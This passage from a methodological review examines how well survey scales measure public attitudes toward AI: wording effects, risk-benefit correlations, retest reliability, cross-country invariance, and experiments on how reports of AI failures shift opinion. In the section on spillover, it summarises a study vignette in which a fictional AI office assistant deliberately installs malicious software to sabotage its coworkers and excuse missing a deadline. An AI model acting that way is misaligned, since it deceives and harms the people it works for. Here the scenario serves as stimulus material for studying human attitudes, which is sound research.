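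Stein and colleagues interpret the extra factor as a wording effect. Agreement bias, or a reluctance to endorse harsh statements, can make answers to negatively worded items correlate for reasons unrelated to AI. The general factor accounts for 79% of the variance that the items share and the wording factor for 21%, so they consider one score sufficient. But the 21% all comes from six items. In a score based on those six alone, the wording factor accounts for 38% of the variance, which is a lot to dismiss in a study of people's concerns.

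The model also can't be used to distinguish a wording effect from a second attitude. The negatively worded items are the ones that criticise AI, so their extra factor could reflect a habit of answering, real worry, or anything else they share. The published loadings imply that the positive and negative items of the ATTARI-12 correlate at about 0.76 once measurement error is removed. The comparable GAAIS figures are the 0.47 and 0.57 above. Both teams therefore found two related groups of items, but the ATTARI-12 team attributed the difference to wording and the GAAIS team to attitude.

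Positive and negative items are more closely related in the ATTARI-12 than in the GAAIS, probably in part because of their content. Both sets of ATTARI-12 items follow the same plan, whereas in the GAAIS the positive items cover topics such as economic opportunities and the negative items cover topics such as spying.

A Chinese scale modelled on the ATTARI-12 gave a different result. Liang, Mao and Reiss (2025), in *Personality traits measured by the HEXACO personality inventory and the dark triad*, asked 547 students about generative AI in academic work. Adding a wording factor did not significantly improve the fit (p = 0.365), and the general factor accounted for 86% of the shared variance. If that is right, balanced wording doesn't always split a scale into two factors. However, their table gives a comparative fit index of 0.95 for a model whose chi-square (38.84) is smaller than its degrees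 of freedom (40). The index is 1 by definition when chi-square is the smaller of the two, so at least one of the published figures is wrong and the result is weak evidence.

### Do different people score high on each subscale?

If the GAAIS subscales measured one attitude, the same kinds of people should score high on both, but Schepman and Rodway found only partial overlap. Optimism, as measured by the Technology Readiness Index, correlated much more strongly with the Positive subscale than with the Negative one (0.58 against 0.22), while insecurity on the same index correlated more strongly with the Negative subscale (0.35 against 0.20).

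This is weaker evidence for two attitudes than it appears because of how the index is worded. Its optimism items are positive and its insecurity items negative, so people who agree with everything would help to produce the same pattern.

The personality results are harder to explain this way, because half the items in that questionnaire are reverse-scored, so habitual agreement mostly cancels out. More conscientious and more agreeable people had higher Negative scores, meaning AI's drawbacks troubled them less (standardised weights of 0.18 and 0.13). Neither trait predicted Positive scores (0.04 and −0.01). These effects are small and come from one sample, but they suggest that the two subscales differ in more than wording.

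### Risk and benefit in 71 scenarios

Agreement bias matters much less if people aren't asked to agree or disagree with statements. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues showed 1,100 people in Germany short predictions about AI in ten years' time, such as "AI improves our health" or "AI determines warfare". Each person rated a random 15 of the 71 predictions on scales from low-risk to high-risk, useless to useful, and negative to positive. The last scale measured overall value.

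The researchers averaged the ratings for each of the 71 scenarios and correlated the averages. Risk and benefit correlated at −0.524, risk and value at −0.800, and benefit and value at +0.904. When they predicted value from risk and benefit together, benefit had the larger weight (0.672, against −0.490 for risk), and the two accounted for 96.5% of the variance in value between scenarios. Benefit therefore predicts people's overall judgment of an AI scenario better than risk does, but risk still improves the prediction considerably.

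Value ratings alone are a poor summary of how people see individual scenarios. On a scale from −100 to +100, self-driving cars averaged 36 for risk, 22 for benefit and 4 for value. "AI is humorous" averaged −23 for risk, −7 for benefit and 10 for value. Respondents rated both close to neutral in value, but they saw self-driving cars as useful though risky, and humorous AI as neither very risky nor very useful.

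### Why scenarios and people give different correlations

A correlation across scenarios shows whether people see the riskier uses of AI as less useful, while a correlation across people shows whether those who see more risk in AI also see less benefit. The two correlations can even have opposite signs, as in this invented example, where an optimist and a pessimist rate two uses of AI from 1 to 5.

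| | Optimist | Pessimist | Average for the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI diagnosis | benefit 5, risk 3 | benefit 3, risk 5 | benefit 4, risk 4 |
| AI playlists | benefit 3, risk 1 | benefit 1, risk 3 | benefit 2, risk 2 |
| **Average for the person** | benefit 4, risk 2 | benefit 2, risk 4 | |

Both people consider diagnosis riskier and more useful than the other use, so perceived risk and usefulness are positively correlated across uses. They are negatively correlated across people, because the pessimist considers both uses riskier and less useful than the other person does.

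In the German data, both correlations between risk and benefit are negative. When Brauner and colleagues averaged each person's ratings, risk and benefit correlated at −0.639 across people, and benefit and value at +0.869. The correlations across people are the relevant ones for the dispute over scales, because an attitude scale compares people.

The figures across scenarios also depend on which scenarios the researchers chose. A list that includes both "AI is misused by criminals" and "AI improves our health" is bound to produce some negative correlation between risk and benefit, and Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their selection may have created spurious patterns. Averaging each scenario's ratings over roughly 230 people removes most of the individual disagreement, which helps explain how two ratings can account for 96.5% of the variance in a third.

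Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society*, also report correlations across people and across applications. They wrote three items about AI's risk to society and three about its value, and gave them to 291 people. Factor analysis separated the two sets, which correlated at −0.31. In a second study, 399 other people rated 25 applications, and risk and value correlated at −0.57 across the applications. The correlation across people in that study can't be used until someone corrects the text or the table, because the text describes a negative relationship but the table gives +0.198.

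### Feeling first, judgement second

Alhakami and Slovic reported in 1994 that the riskier people think a technology is, the less beneficial they tend to think it is. The usual explanation is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both risks and benefits by how they feel about the technology. Someone who has a bad feeling about AI judges its risks to be high and its benefits low because of that feeling, rather than estimating each separately. On this account, risk and benefit ratings largely reflect a single attitude, which is how much the person likes or dislikes AI.

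Brauner and colleagues interpret their negative correlation as a bias of this kind, but the correlation alone doesn't establish that. People may have considered AI in warfare and AI in medicine and concluded that the former is riskier and less useful.

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), 119 academic AI experts rated the same scenarios as the public. Their risk and benefit ratings were less strongly correlated (−0.295) than the public's (−0.639). Experts also gave risk less weight in their overall judgement, with benefit counting about three times as much as risk for them and about twice as much for the public.

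One would expect this if people with more knowledge rely less on a general feeling. But the researchers recruited the experts through their own contacts, lists of authors and conference presenters, and referrals, and the experts answered in English rather than German. Knowledge is therefore not the only difference between the groups.

The next table compares the correlations across people, with the risk ratings reversed so that 1 would mean a single attitude and 0 would mean two unrelated ones. None of the correlations is corrected for measurement error.

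| Source | Respondents | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Schepman and Rodway, first sample | 304 UK adults | 0.40 |
| Schepman and Rodway, second sample | 300 UK adults | 0.48 |
| Gabbiadini and colleagues | 291 online participants | 0.31 |
| Brauner and colleagues, public | 1,100 German adults | 0.64 |
| Brauner and colleagues, experts | 119 AI researchers | 0.30 |

The German public has the highest figure, for at least two possible reasons. Rating opposites avoids the agreement bias that lowers the correlation between GAAIS subscales, and rating the risk and benefit of the same scenario together may encourage people to make their answers match. In every sample, risk and benefit behave like two distinct but related attitudes.

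### A test that would separate attitude from wording

The affect heuristic and the wording effect explain different things, and both could be true. The heuristic is a reason why the two scores correlate at all, and wording is a reason why the correlation falls short of 1. To find out how much of the shortfall is due to wording, researchers need to vary wording and content independently, with items such as these:

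| | Favourable wording | Unfavourable wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefit** | AI makes people's lives better | AI does little to improve people's lives |
| **Risk** | AI is safe for people to use | AI puts people in danger |

If the answers group by row, people hold separate views about benefit and risk. If they group by column, the two factors come mostly from wording. If all four group together once the unfavourable items are reverse-scored, people hold one attitude.

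Existing scales mostly fill only the top-left and bottom-right cells. Stein and colleagues balanced favourable and unfavourable wording within thinking, feeling and behaviour, but not within benefit and risk. The threat item that Grassini dropped from the AIAS-4 differed from the other four in both content and wording, so either difference could explain its weak correlations with them.

A second check would use a questionnaire on an unrelated subject, such as public transport. The extra factor in the negative AI items should also predict how people respond to complaints about buses if it reflects a habit in how they answer negative items, but not if it reflects worry about AI.

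Testing the affect heuristic requires an experiment. Researchers could tell a random half of participants that an AI system has turned out to be more useful than expected, say nothing about its safety, and ask all participants how risky it is. Lower risk ratings in the informed group would support the heuristic, particularly if participants' feelings about the system had also changed.

### What a total score hides

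An average of the two subscales can't distinguish an indifferent person, who scores 3 on both, from an ambivalent one, who scores 5 on Positive and 1 on Negative. A 1 on Negative means strongly agreeing that AI is dangerous, sinister and a tool for spying. Some researchers instead add up all 20 GAAIS items, of which 12 are Positive and only 8 are Negative. The indifferent person then gets 60 out of 100 and the ambivalent person 68, which makes the ambivalent person look mildly positive about AI.

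*Mechanisms of nurses' AI use intention formation in Sichuan, Yunnan, and Beijing* (2025) reports a mean total of 69.33 for 878 nurses, very close to what that ambivalent person would get. The nurses could have reached this total by being mildly favourable on both subscales, with a mean of 3.47 on each. They could equally have reached it by being enthusiastic and rather worried, with means of 4.00 on Positive and 2.67 on Negative.

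The reported alphas suggest that the total score is a particularly poor summary here. They are 0.952 for the Positive items and 0.955 for the Negative ones, but only 0.903 for all 20 together. Adding items normally raises alpha if they measure the same thing. If the items vary about equally, these values imply a correlation of almost exactly zero between the subscales. How much a nurse appreciated AI's benefits would then be practically unrelated to how much they worried about its drawbacks, although habitual agreement could be part of the reason.

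A total score is easier to defend for the ATTARI-12, because its items were balanced for this purpose and its positive and negative items correlate much more strongly. Even then, researchers can easily report a separate mean for the negative items. In the nurses' study, the researchers attribute 14.58% of the effect of AI literacy on willingness to use AI to a path through general attitudes, and they recommend promotional activities to improve those attitudes. A hospital can't tell from the total alone whether its campaign should try to make nurses more enthusiastic or less worried.

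## Do the scales measure the same thing across people, languages and years?

A hospital would have to give nurses the same scale before and after a campaign to find out whether it had changed their attitudes to AI. A scale has good test-retest reliability if people whose attitudes stay the same get about the same score both times. It is responsive if scores change when attitudes change.

A scale can be stable without being sensitive to change. An item that nearly everyone agrees with will get the same answers before and after a campaign, and probably after a scandal too. Cronbach's alpha is not evidence of stability or sensitivity to change, because it comes from a single sitting.

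Experiments on AI harm need a scale that is both responsive to changes in attitude and reliable on retest. If scores stay the same after participants read negative cases, and nobody has shown that the scale is responsive, either the attitudes held or the scale failed to detect the change. A fall in scores in a small group may be noise if the scale has poor retest reliability.

### Retesting the same people

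In *Psychometric Properties of the General Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence Scale* (2025), Sadri Damirchi, Abbasi and colleagues gave a Persian version of the GAAIS to 45 students twice, 16 days apart. Scores correlated between sessions at 0.69 on the Positive subscale and 0.74 on the Negative one. These figures are rough because the sample was so small, with 95% confidence intervals of about 0.50 to 0.82 for the Positive subscale and about 0.57 to 0.85 for the Negative one.

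Even if 0.69 is exactly right, it is too low for tracking individuals. Suppose that nobody's attitude changes and the spread of scores stays the same. About 95% of people will then shift between sittings by no more than

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2\,(1 - 0.69)} \approx 1.54$$

standard deviations, so only a larger shift in one person would be hard to put down to chance. For the mean of 100 people the figure drops to about 0.15 standard deviations, because most of the random shifts cancel. The scale is therefore much better at detecting change in groups than in individuals.

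An ordinary correlation also does not detect a shift that everyone shares. If three people score 2, 3 and 4 in March and 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 in September, the correlation is a perfect 1, although all three have become less favourable. Some versions of the intraclass correlation, another retest statistic, are lowered by such a shift, and one common version gives 0.89 here.

In the largest retest so far, Vo, Chen and Woode gave the GAAIS and the five-item ATAI to 1,076 adults in Australia in 2023, and 426 of them answered again six months later. *Assessing the Psychometric Properties of Two Instruments Measuring Attitudes Towards AI*, presented at a health economics conference in 2026, reports that factor analysis confirmed the original two-factor structure of both scales, though the fit improved after the team adjusted the models. Intraclass correlations showed strong retest reliability for four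 of the five ATAI items and 12 of the 20 GAAIS items.

Vo and colleagues calculated these correlations only for participants with stable attitudes to AI, since real changes of mind would otherwise look like unreliability. That was sensible in 2023, when many people were trying ChatGPT for the first time. Eight GAAIS items still fell short. This is less alarming given that a single item is noisier than a subscale mean, but it is a good reason not to base an argument on one GAAIS item. Only 40% of the original sample took the second survey, and those who did may have steadier views than those who didn't.

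For responsiveness, the team looked at participants who reported that their attitude had changed and calculated the standardised mean difference:

$$\frac{\text{later mean} - \text{earlier mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

A fall from 3.6 to 3.3 with a standard deviation of 0.6 is a standardized change of −0.5, usually considered medium-sized. The conference abstract describes this method but gives no results for it, so the responsiveness of the two scales remains unknown. The figures would also depend on how well people remember their views from six months earlier. A scale that detects a change over six months might still miss a smaller one produced by ten minutes of reading.

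### What happened to the GAAIS in translation

Translators of the GAAIS have mostly followed the standard procedure. One person translates the items, another translates them back into English, and the team compares the result with the original. Several teams then found that some items no longer belonged with the rest.

The *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* tested all 20 items with 644 respondents. The two-factor model fitted poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.851. The researchers removed two positive and two negative items with loadings below 0.40, leaving 16, and allowed the errors of three pairs of similar items to correlate. These changes raised the index to 0.926. A Chinese version that Qi and colleagues used has 15 items, eight positive and seven negative.

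Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025), in *GAAIS-J*, surveyed 3,689 people in Japan and dropped only one item, "Organizations use AI unethically". Its loading was 0.17, compared with 0.41 in the UK. They suggest that answers depend on how much people trust institutions, which differs between Japan and English-speaking countries. This is plausible but untested. If it is right, the item has the same weakness in Britain, where someone who distrusts all large companies will agree with it whatever they think of AI.

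Even a single missing item changes the mean. The 304 UK adults in Schepman and Rodway's second study averaged 3.10 on the eight Negative items and 2.69 on one of them, about unethical organisations. Without that item, which the Japanese version omits, the same answers average 3.16, so they look slightly more relaxed about AI. The difference is small, but it can grow as translators remove more items. Researchers comparing two versions should calculate both means from the shared items.

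Scores from versions with all 20 items can be just as hard to compare. In the full Iranian sample of 414, scores on the 12 Positive items ranged from 12 to 29, although answers coded from 1 to 5 could total as much as 60. Taken literally, these scores mean that no student averaged as high as "neutral" about AI's benefits, even though the team had recruited them partly for their familiarity with technology. More likely, the coding differed from the published description. Either way, the Iranian mean should not be compared with the British one.

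### Which groups can researchers compare?

Even with identical items and coding, people with the same attitude may answer differently. Tests of measurement invariance treat each answer as

$$\text{answer} = \text{intercept} + \text{loading} \times \text{attitude} + \text{error}$$

and check how much of this equation is the same in each group. Configural invariance means that the same items belong to the same factors. Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal, so researchers can compare how attitudes relate to, say, age or income. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, and only then can they compare group means. Strict invariance adds equal error variances.

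For example, suppose that people in two countries feel the same about AI, but those in one country are more cynical about companies and agree more readily that organisations use AI unethically. That item then has a different intercept in the two countries, and the more cynical country's mean score overstates how worried its people are about AI.

| Scale | Groups | Result | Are the means comparable? |
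|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish GAAIS, 16 items | Men and women | Strict invariance | Yes |
| Chinese ATTARI-12 | Male and female students | Scalar invariance | Yes |
| Chinese ATTARI-12 | Science and humanities students | Scalar invariance on one criterion, not on another | With caution |
| TAI | AI in loans, hiring and medicine | Partial scalar invariance | With caution |
| AIAS-4 | Poland, the USA and the UK | Partial metric invariance | No |

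*Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports the Chinese ATTARI-12 results, from a survey of 920 undergraduates at one university. Requiring equal intercepts for science and humanities students made the fit significantly worse on a chi-square test (p = 0.021), but the comparative fit index fell by only 0.005, within the limit of 0.01 that the team had set. Li and colleagues call this partial scalar invariance. The term normally means that researchers have found the items responsible for the worse fit and let their intercepts differ. Kieslich and colleagues did this with the TAI, the scale of perceived threats, and had to drop only two of 16 equality constraints.

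In the same Chinese data, the six positive and six negative items of the ATTARI-12 formed separate factors, which correlated at 0.47 in one half of the sample and 0.61 in the other. This fits poorly with the single score that the scale is meant to give. Men and women can therefore be compared on two separate scores, but the study did not test whether they can be compared on one total.

In the only comparison between countries in the table, *Measurement invariance of the artificial intelligence attitude scale (AIAS-4)* (Talik, Talik and Grassini, 2025) did not find scalar invariance across Poland, the USA and the UK, so a higher mean in one of these countries could come from how people there use the scale. Polls of many countries can also differ in when their fieldwork took place. *Conditional Values* (2026) analyses attitudes to AI in 24 national samples, 16 of which began fieldwork in 2024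 and eight in 2025. It notes that its checks don't establish invariance across languages, and that the effect of timing can't be separated from differences between countries.

Teams translating the GAAIS have mostly fitted the two-factor model to answers from their own country. Yamaguchi and colleagues recommend their version for international comparisons, but they did not test invariance, and a similar factor structure in two countries is not enough to compare means or correlations. In Australia, people over 60 were more positive about AI and less fearful than younger adults, whereas in Japan age was practically unrelated to either subscale. This may reflect real differences between older people in the two countries, differences in how the items work, or differences in the samples, since the Japanese respondents came from a survey company's online panel.

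A finding of scalar invariance doesn't rule out a general difference in how two groups answer questionnaires. Invariance tests find an odd item by comparing it with the others, so if politeness raises one group's answers to all the positive items by similar amounts, the test can't distinguish the increase from a more favourable attitude.

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same imbalance in the evidence in healthcare. In *Artificial Intelligence Attitude Measurement Instruments in Healthcare*, they assessed 17 attitude scales from 30 studies using COSMIN, a set of standards for health questionnaires. Most scales had satisfactory factor structures and internal consistency, which researchers can calculate from a single survey. There was much less evidence on whether the items cover the right content, work across cultures and produce scores that agree with an outside criterion. Hu and colleagues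 still gave nine of the scales their top recommendation. A hospital that picks one of these nine has little assurance that its scores can be compared with those of a hospital abroad.

### What people picture when they read "AI"

The items don't name a particular use of AI, so the answers depend partly on which use respondents picture. Someone thinking of a chatbot that helps with letters will probably disagree that AI is sinister, but might agree when thinking of cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. Li and colleagues tested invariance across academic subjects because they expected science students to think of AI as a technical system and humanities students to consider its social and ethical side.

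Rewording can also widen what an item covers. One item that Krägeloh and colleagues adapted expressed a fear that humanoid robots "will make us forget what it is like to be human". With "AI" in place of "humanoid robots", the item covers both a robot that looks like a person and a program that recommends films, which don't raise this fear in the same way.

What people typically picture when they read "AI" has changed since the first scales appeared, and this can shift a mean score even if nobody changes their mind about any particular system. Suppose people rate chatbots 4 out of 5 and surveillance systems 2. If half of them think of each when they read "AI", the mean is 3.0. If 80% later think of chatbots, it rises to 3.6. Whether this counts as a change in attitude depends on the research question. People do respond differently to the word "AI", which may matter for a political campaign,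 but it would be wrong to report that they had become more relaxed about surveillance. The mean could also shift within one session if a negative case brings a particular system to mind.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) argues that most people know AI from everyday uses and extend their general view of it to uses they know little about. This fits the results of its January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, in which seeing AI as beneficial was the strongest predictor of support for military AI. However, people who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The paper suggests that some respondents consider military AI risky but strategically necessary. A high risk rating therefore does not always indicate opposition.

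Researchers can test how the term "AI" affects responses by varying it at random. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) does this for decision-making systems, to see whether the choice of term affects how people perceive and evaluate them. With the GAAIS, a third of participants could rate "Algorithms are used to spy on people", a third the same statement about computer programs, and a third the original statement about AI. Differences between the groups would show how much the label affects scores.

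A simpler method is to ask respondents which system they had in mind. Survey designers often do this in cognitive interviews, in which people explain how they understood each question. Krägeloh and colleagues held no formal interviews of this kind, and the Spanish team did no pilot test. One open question after the scale ("What did you think of when you read 'AI'?") would take seconds to answer and would let researchers compare people who had pictured the same thing. Another option is to use a narrower term. The scale in *Developing and Validating the Chinese Version* refers to large language models instead of AI, which is clearer to respondents but no longer measures a general attitude to AI.

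### Items that have aged

Some items are closer to factual claims than to evaluations, and the facts have changed. One Positive GAAIS item concerns whether AI systems can perform better than humans. In early 2021, agreeing with it probably indicated some faith in the technology. AI now outperforms people at many tasks, and someone who strongly dislikes it can agree with the item just because they know this. A person who moves from "disagree" to "agree" on this item raises their mean on the 12 Positive items by 0.17, even if they like AI no better than before.

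The item "I think artificially intelligent systems make many errors" has the reverse problem. Someone who happily uses a chatbot every day has seen it make mistakes and may agree for that reason. Because the Negative subscale is reverse-scored, moving from "disagree" to "agree" lowers its mean by 0.25 and makes an experienced user look more worried. The item's loading was only 0.31 in the UK but 0.68 in Iranian data from 2023 and 2024. Beliefs about errors may be more closely tied to dislike of AI in Iran, or the different translation and statistical method may explain the gap.

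The ATTARI-12 item "I would rather choose a technology with AI than one without it" may be becoming outdated for another reason. It had the lowest mean of the 12 items in the Chinese study, 3.15, and a comparatively low loading. Li and colleagues suggest that students were unsure or had little experience of products with AI. But the item also makes sense only if people can still choose a product without AI, which is becoming harder with phones and office software.

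The items of the Short GAAIS-10 formed the same two subscales in the 2024 sample that Schepman and Rodway collected. This is only partly reassuring, because items can stay in the same groups while people with the same attitude come to answer them differently. To detect this drift, researchers need to compare people from different years who have the same overall attitude and see whether the later group agrees more with a particular item.

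Krägeloh and colleagues ran this kind of check by age. They removed one positive item because people aged 18 to 35 agreed with it more than people over 57 with the same overall attitude did. Schepman and Rodway's UK samples from 2021, 2022 and 2024 would allow the same check by survey year. It would show whether particular items have drifted relative to the others, but not whether all of them have drifted together.

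Replacing an outdated item updates the scale but breaks the comparison with earlier years. Researchers who want to track attitudes over time can keep the original wording and calculate each subscale mean twice, with and without the items on errors and performance. If the trend appears only when those items are included, it may reflect what people have learned about AI more than how they feel about it.

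## Do general attitudes to AI worsen after people read about a harmful case?

A few minutes' reading can also change what people know about AI. An experiment could randomly assign half its participants to read about a hiring program that rejects women and the other half to read about one that works as intended, then have everyone complete the GAAIS. Because the assignment is random, a clearly lower average in the first group would mean that the account had lowered the scores.

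The experiments closest to this design all measure something narrower than general attitudes. Participants judge, for example, whether AIs would act immorally, whether another algorithm would make the same mistake, or what AI will do to humanity. Their answers are mostly less favourable after bad news. The differences are large when the question repeats the theme of the story and small otherwise.

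### From one assistant to all AIs

Spillover occurs when a judgement about one AI system spreads to other systems or to AI in general. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested for it with a story about an office assistant that does calculations and looks up information. On the day of an important deadline, the assistant downloads malicious software onto the company's equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. This disrupts its coworkers' work, and many are scolded for poor performance. In the neutral version, the assistant follows standard procedure to download specialised software, and everyone carries on as usual.

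In Study 1, 720 people in the United States read one of these versions. The assistant was a chatbot for some participants and a human for others. Participants then rated both the assistant and its group (chatbot assistants or human personal assistants in general). For six of the items, they rated how likely the assistant or group was to do something wrong, such as "do something illegal even if an authority figure told them not to", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much).

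People rated chatbot assistants in general worse on these items after the malicious story (a mean of 3.93) than after the neutral one (2.74). Judging from the published standard errors, the difference is about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for a short piece of fiction. But reading about a malicious human assistant also worsened ratings of human assistants in general (3.49 against 2.67), and the two effects did not differ significantly (p = 0.07).

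In Study 2, which used broader groups, 684 people read about an assistant called Ezal, described as either "a human assistant" or "a smart artificial assistant". They then rated Ezal, AIs in general and humans in general. The table gives the ratings of immoral behaviour for Ezal and for Ezal's group.

| | After the malicious story | After the neutral story |
|---|---|---|
| Ezal, an AI | 5.17 | 2.38 |
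| AIs in general | 3.61 | 2.51 |
| Ezal, a human | 5.58 | 2.70 |
| Humans in general | 4.15 | 4.05 |

The malicious story about an AI named Ezal raised Ezal's rating by 2.79 points and the rating of AIs in general by 1.10 points, about two-fifths as much. The malicious story about a human Ezal made practically no difference to what people thought of humans in general (p = 0.99).

Participants also agreed less that AIs deserve moral concern, such as respectful treatment, after reading about the malicious AI (3.65 against 4.28). The corresponding figures for humans are 6.34 and 6.59, which Manoli and colleagues treat as no effect (p = 0.47). That interpretation is open to doubt because the difference is more than three times its standard error when calculated from the published errors for those two groups alone. Their test pools the variation in all four groups, and opinions about AIs varied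 much more than opinions about humans. The evidence for a contrast between AIs and humans is therefore stronger for immoral behaviour than for moral concern.

The "double standard" in the title is that one story moves people's ratings of AIs more than their ratings of humans. Even after the malicious story, participants expected less wrongdoing from AIs (3.61) than from humans (4.15). The researchers suggest that people see AIs as a uniform group and humans as a varied one. They also suggest that people have too little experience of AIs to hold settled views about them, whereas one more dishonest colleague adds little to a lifetime's knowledge of humans. The experiments did not test either explanation.

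The study measured attitudes to AIs in general, but only to their moral character and moral standing. Someone can decide that AIs are more likely to misbehave and still find them useful and exciting. The story is also unusual, because its AI sabotages an employer to get out of work, whereas in many real cases the system is merely faulty or biased. The spillover could well be smaller among people who skim, since the results come from attentive readers. In Study 2, the researchers excluded 182 of the 866 people they recruited for incomplete answers or failed checks, including a question about whether Ezal was an AI or a human.

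### One faulty algorithm and the next

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, studied failures more like those in the news. In 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, they found that people generalise from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm more than from one person's failure to another person, an effect they call algorithmic transference.

In their Study 2, for example, 502 participants first read that 35 to 40 percent of unemployment benefit calculations in the United States are inaccurate. They then read that the state of Michigan had used either an algorithm or a person to calculate these benefits, and that a review had found most of the calculations wrong. Finally, they rated how likely an algorithm (or a person) doing the same job in Arkansas was to make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average rating was 5.44 for the algorithm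 and 4.77 for the person, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations.

The proposed cause is that people see AI systems as all alike. Psychologists have found that people see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. Someone who sees all algorithms as much the same would think that an algorithm in Arkansas will probably repeat the errors of one in Michigan. Participants did rate benefits algorithms as more alike than benefits officials (5.60 against 4.46), and in a statistical analysis this perception accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point difference in expected errors.

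That analysis can't establish the cause, because participants rated the similarity after predicting the errors and may have chosen answers that justified their predictions. Study 3 is better evidence. Longoni and colleagues told a random half of its 403 participants that different states use different contractors, so the algorithms "share very few similarities". Those who had read about a person got an equivalent statement about people. Without this information, the expected-error ratings were 5.28 for the algorithm and 4.39 for the person. With it, they were 4.64 and 4.45, a difference that could be due to chance. But the wording is so blunt that some participants may have taken it as a hint about how to answer.

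Ignorance of the technology doesn't seem to explain the effect. Participants in Study 2 took a 16-question test on AI and algorithms, and high and low scorers showed the same gap. A separate sample of 202 people who worked or had trained in computing and technology also rated a second algorithm as more likely to fail than a second person (5.30 vs. 4.78).

The series is seriously limited as evidence that attitudes worsen, because every participant read about a failure and no group shows what people expected of the second algorithm beforehand. Participants might have rated it at 5.44 anyway. The opening statement about inaccurate calculations gives everyone the same overall error rate, but doesn't separate human errors from software errors. Study 3 provides some evidence that prior distrust isn't the whole explanation. Learning that the algorithms differ from one another lowered the rating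 by 0.64, which should not have happened if participants had simply distrusted benefits algorithms all along.

The same problem affects an otherwise useful result about baseline attitudes. In Study 4, 400 people rated their discomfort with technology before they read about a failure. The gap between algorithm and person was clear only among those who scored above about 3.2 out of 5, a little below the average. Reading about a failure may affect uneasy people more, or uneasy people may expect algorithms to fail whatever they have just read. The design can't separate these possibilities.

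Small changes to the account or to the question can reduce or remove the effect. In Study 5, participants who read about a faulty algorithm all read the same account, but some then rated an algorithm acting alone and others rated one that would only assist a human official. The second group expected fewer errors (4.30 against 5.39), and no more than people who had read about a human failure and rated another human (4.60). In another experiment, participants generalised less when the account blamed a brand instead of an algorithm (4.21 against 5.14). A case that begins "the company's managers ignored warnings about the software" might therefore harm opinion of AI less than one that begins "the algorithm wrongly accused thousands", even if the events are identical.

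In three experiments, participants also said whether they would apply for a public service if they needed it and an algorithm (or a person) handled the claims. Those who had read about a failed algorithm were less willing to apply, by 0.27 to 0.55 standard deviations. This question and the ratings of expected errors both concern a specific service, so neither measures attitudes to AI in general. Someone can expect the Arkansas algorithm to make mistakes and have no complaint about medical AI or translation software.

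### Some failures count for more than others

Two equally harmful errors can have different effects on opinion. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people judge an AI by what would be hard for a human. A calculation that would trip up most adults is forgivable, but a mistake that a child would avoid suggests that the system is no good at all. They call this human projection and write it as

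$$\text{perceived difficulty for AI} = \lambda \times \text{difficulty for people} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{actual difficulty for AI}$$

where λ runs from 0 to 1. At 1, people assume that AI finds hard exactly what they find hard, and at 0 they judge it on its own terms.

Suppose a user thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be good or poor at mathematics. A good chatbot fails 2% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, while a poor one fails 20% and 80%. If the chatbot fails a hard problem, the chance that it is good drops from 50% to 38% (50 out of 130). If it fails an easy problem, the chance drops to 9% (2 out of 22). This reasoning holds only if AI finds the same problems easy that people do.

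Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, a much weaker system than today's. It solved 82% of them, and its failures were unrelated to how many people got a problem wrong. Participants nonetheless expected it to do much better on problems that are easy for people. After seeing it fail one problem, they lowered their estimate of its chances on another, and the drop was about 5 percentage points larger if the failed problem was easy for people than if it was hard. When they judged a human test-taker, the difference was about 11 points. People therefore rely on human difficulty less when judging AI than when judging one another, but they still rely on it where it doesn't predict performance.

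The researchers then tested this on a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which the chatbot had misunderstood the question. Half saw mistakes that a person might make, like answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. The other half saw stranger mistakes, more like answering that question with advice on baby food. A separate group of parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless.

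Belief in the chatbot's performance fell 80% further after the strange mistakes, and trust fell 75% further. At the end, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% and 3.3%, respectively, went on to use it. These shares amount to about 6 and 15 people, so this difference (p = 0.045) is fragile.

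These outcomes all concern the system that made the mistake, not other AIs, but the choice of cases could affect general-attitude scores in the same way. A team that uses memorable failures as its negative cases, such as a program mistaking a bald head for a football, may find a larger drop in scores than a team that uses equally harmful but more ordinary ones. Reporting the severity of the cases would not be enough to explain the difference.

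### When the bad news is about AI as a whole

Some texts criticise AI as a category, so readers don't have to generalise from one system. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) recruited a sample of 2,142 people designed to represent the United States. Some read that AI could use as much electricity as a whole country, such as Ireland. Others read that AI could cut energy use and emissions from buildings, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment, their own life, their work and humanity, each from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

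The critical text lowered the rating for the environment, which was its subject, by 29.4 points. The rating for humanity, which the text did not discuss directly, fell by 10.5 points (p = 0.001). Of all the outcomes in these experiments, this one is closest to a general-attitude item, and it resembles the GAAIS and AIAS-4 statements about AI's benefits to society. The ratings for people's own life and work fell by only about 5.7 points each, and these drops were no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the control variables.

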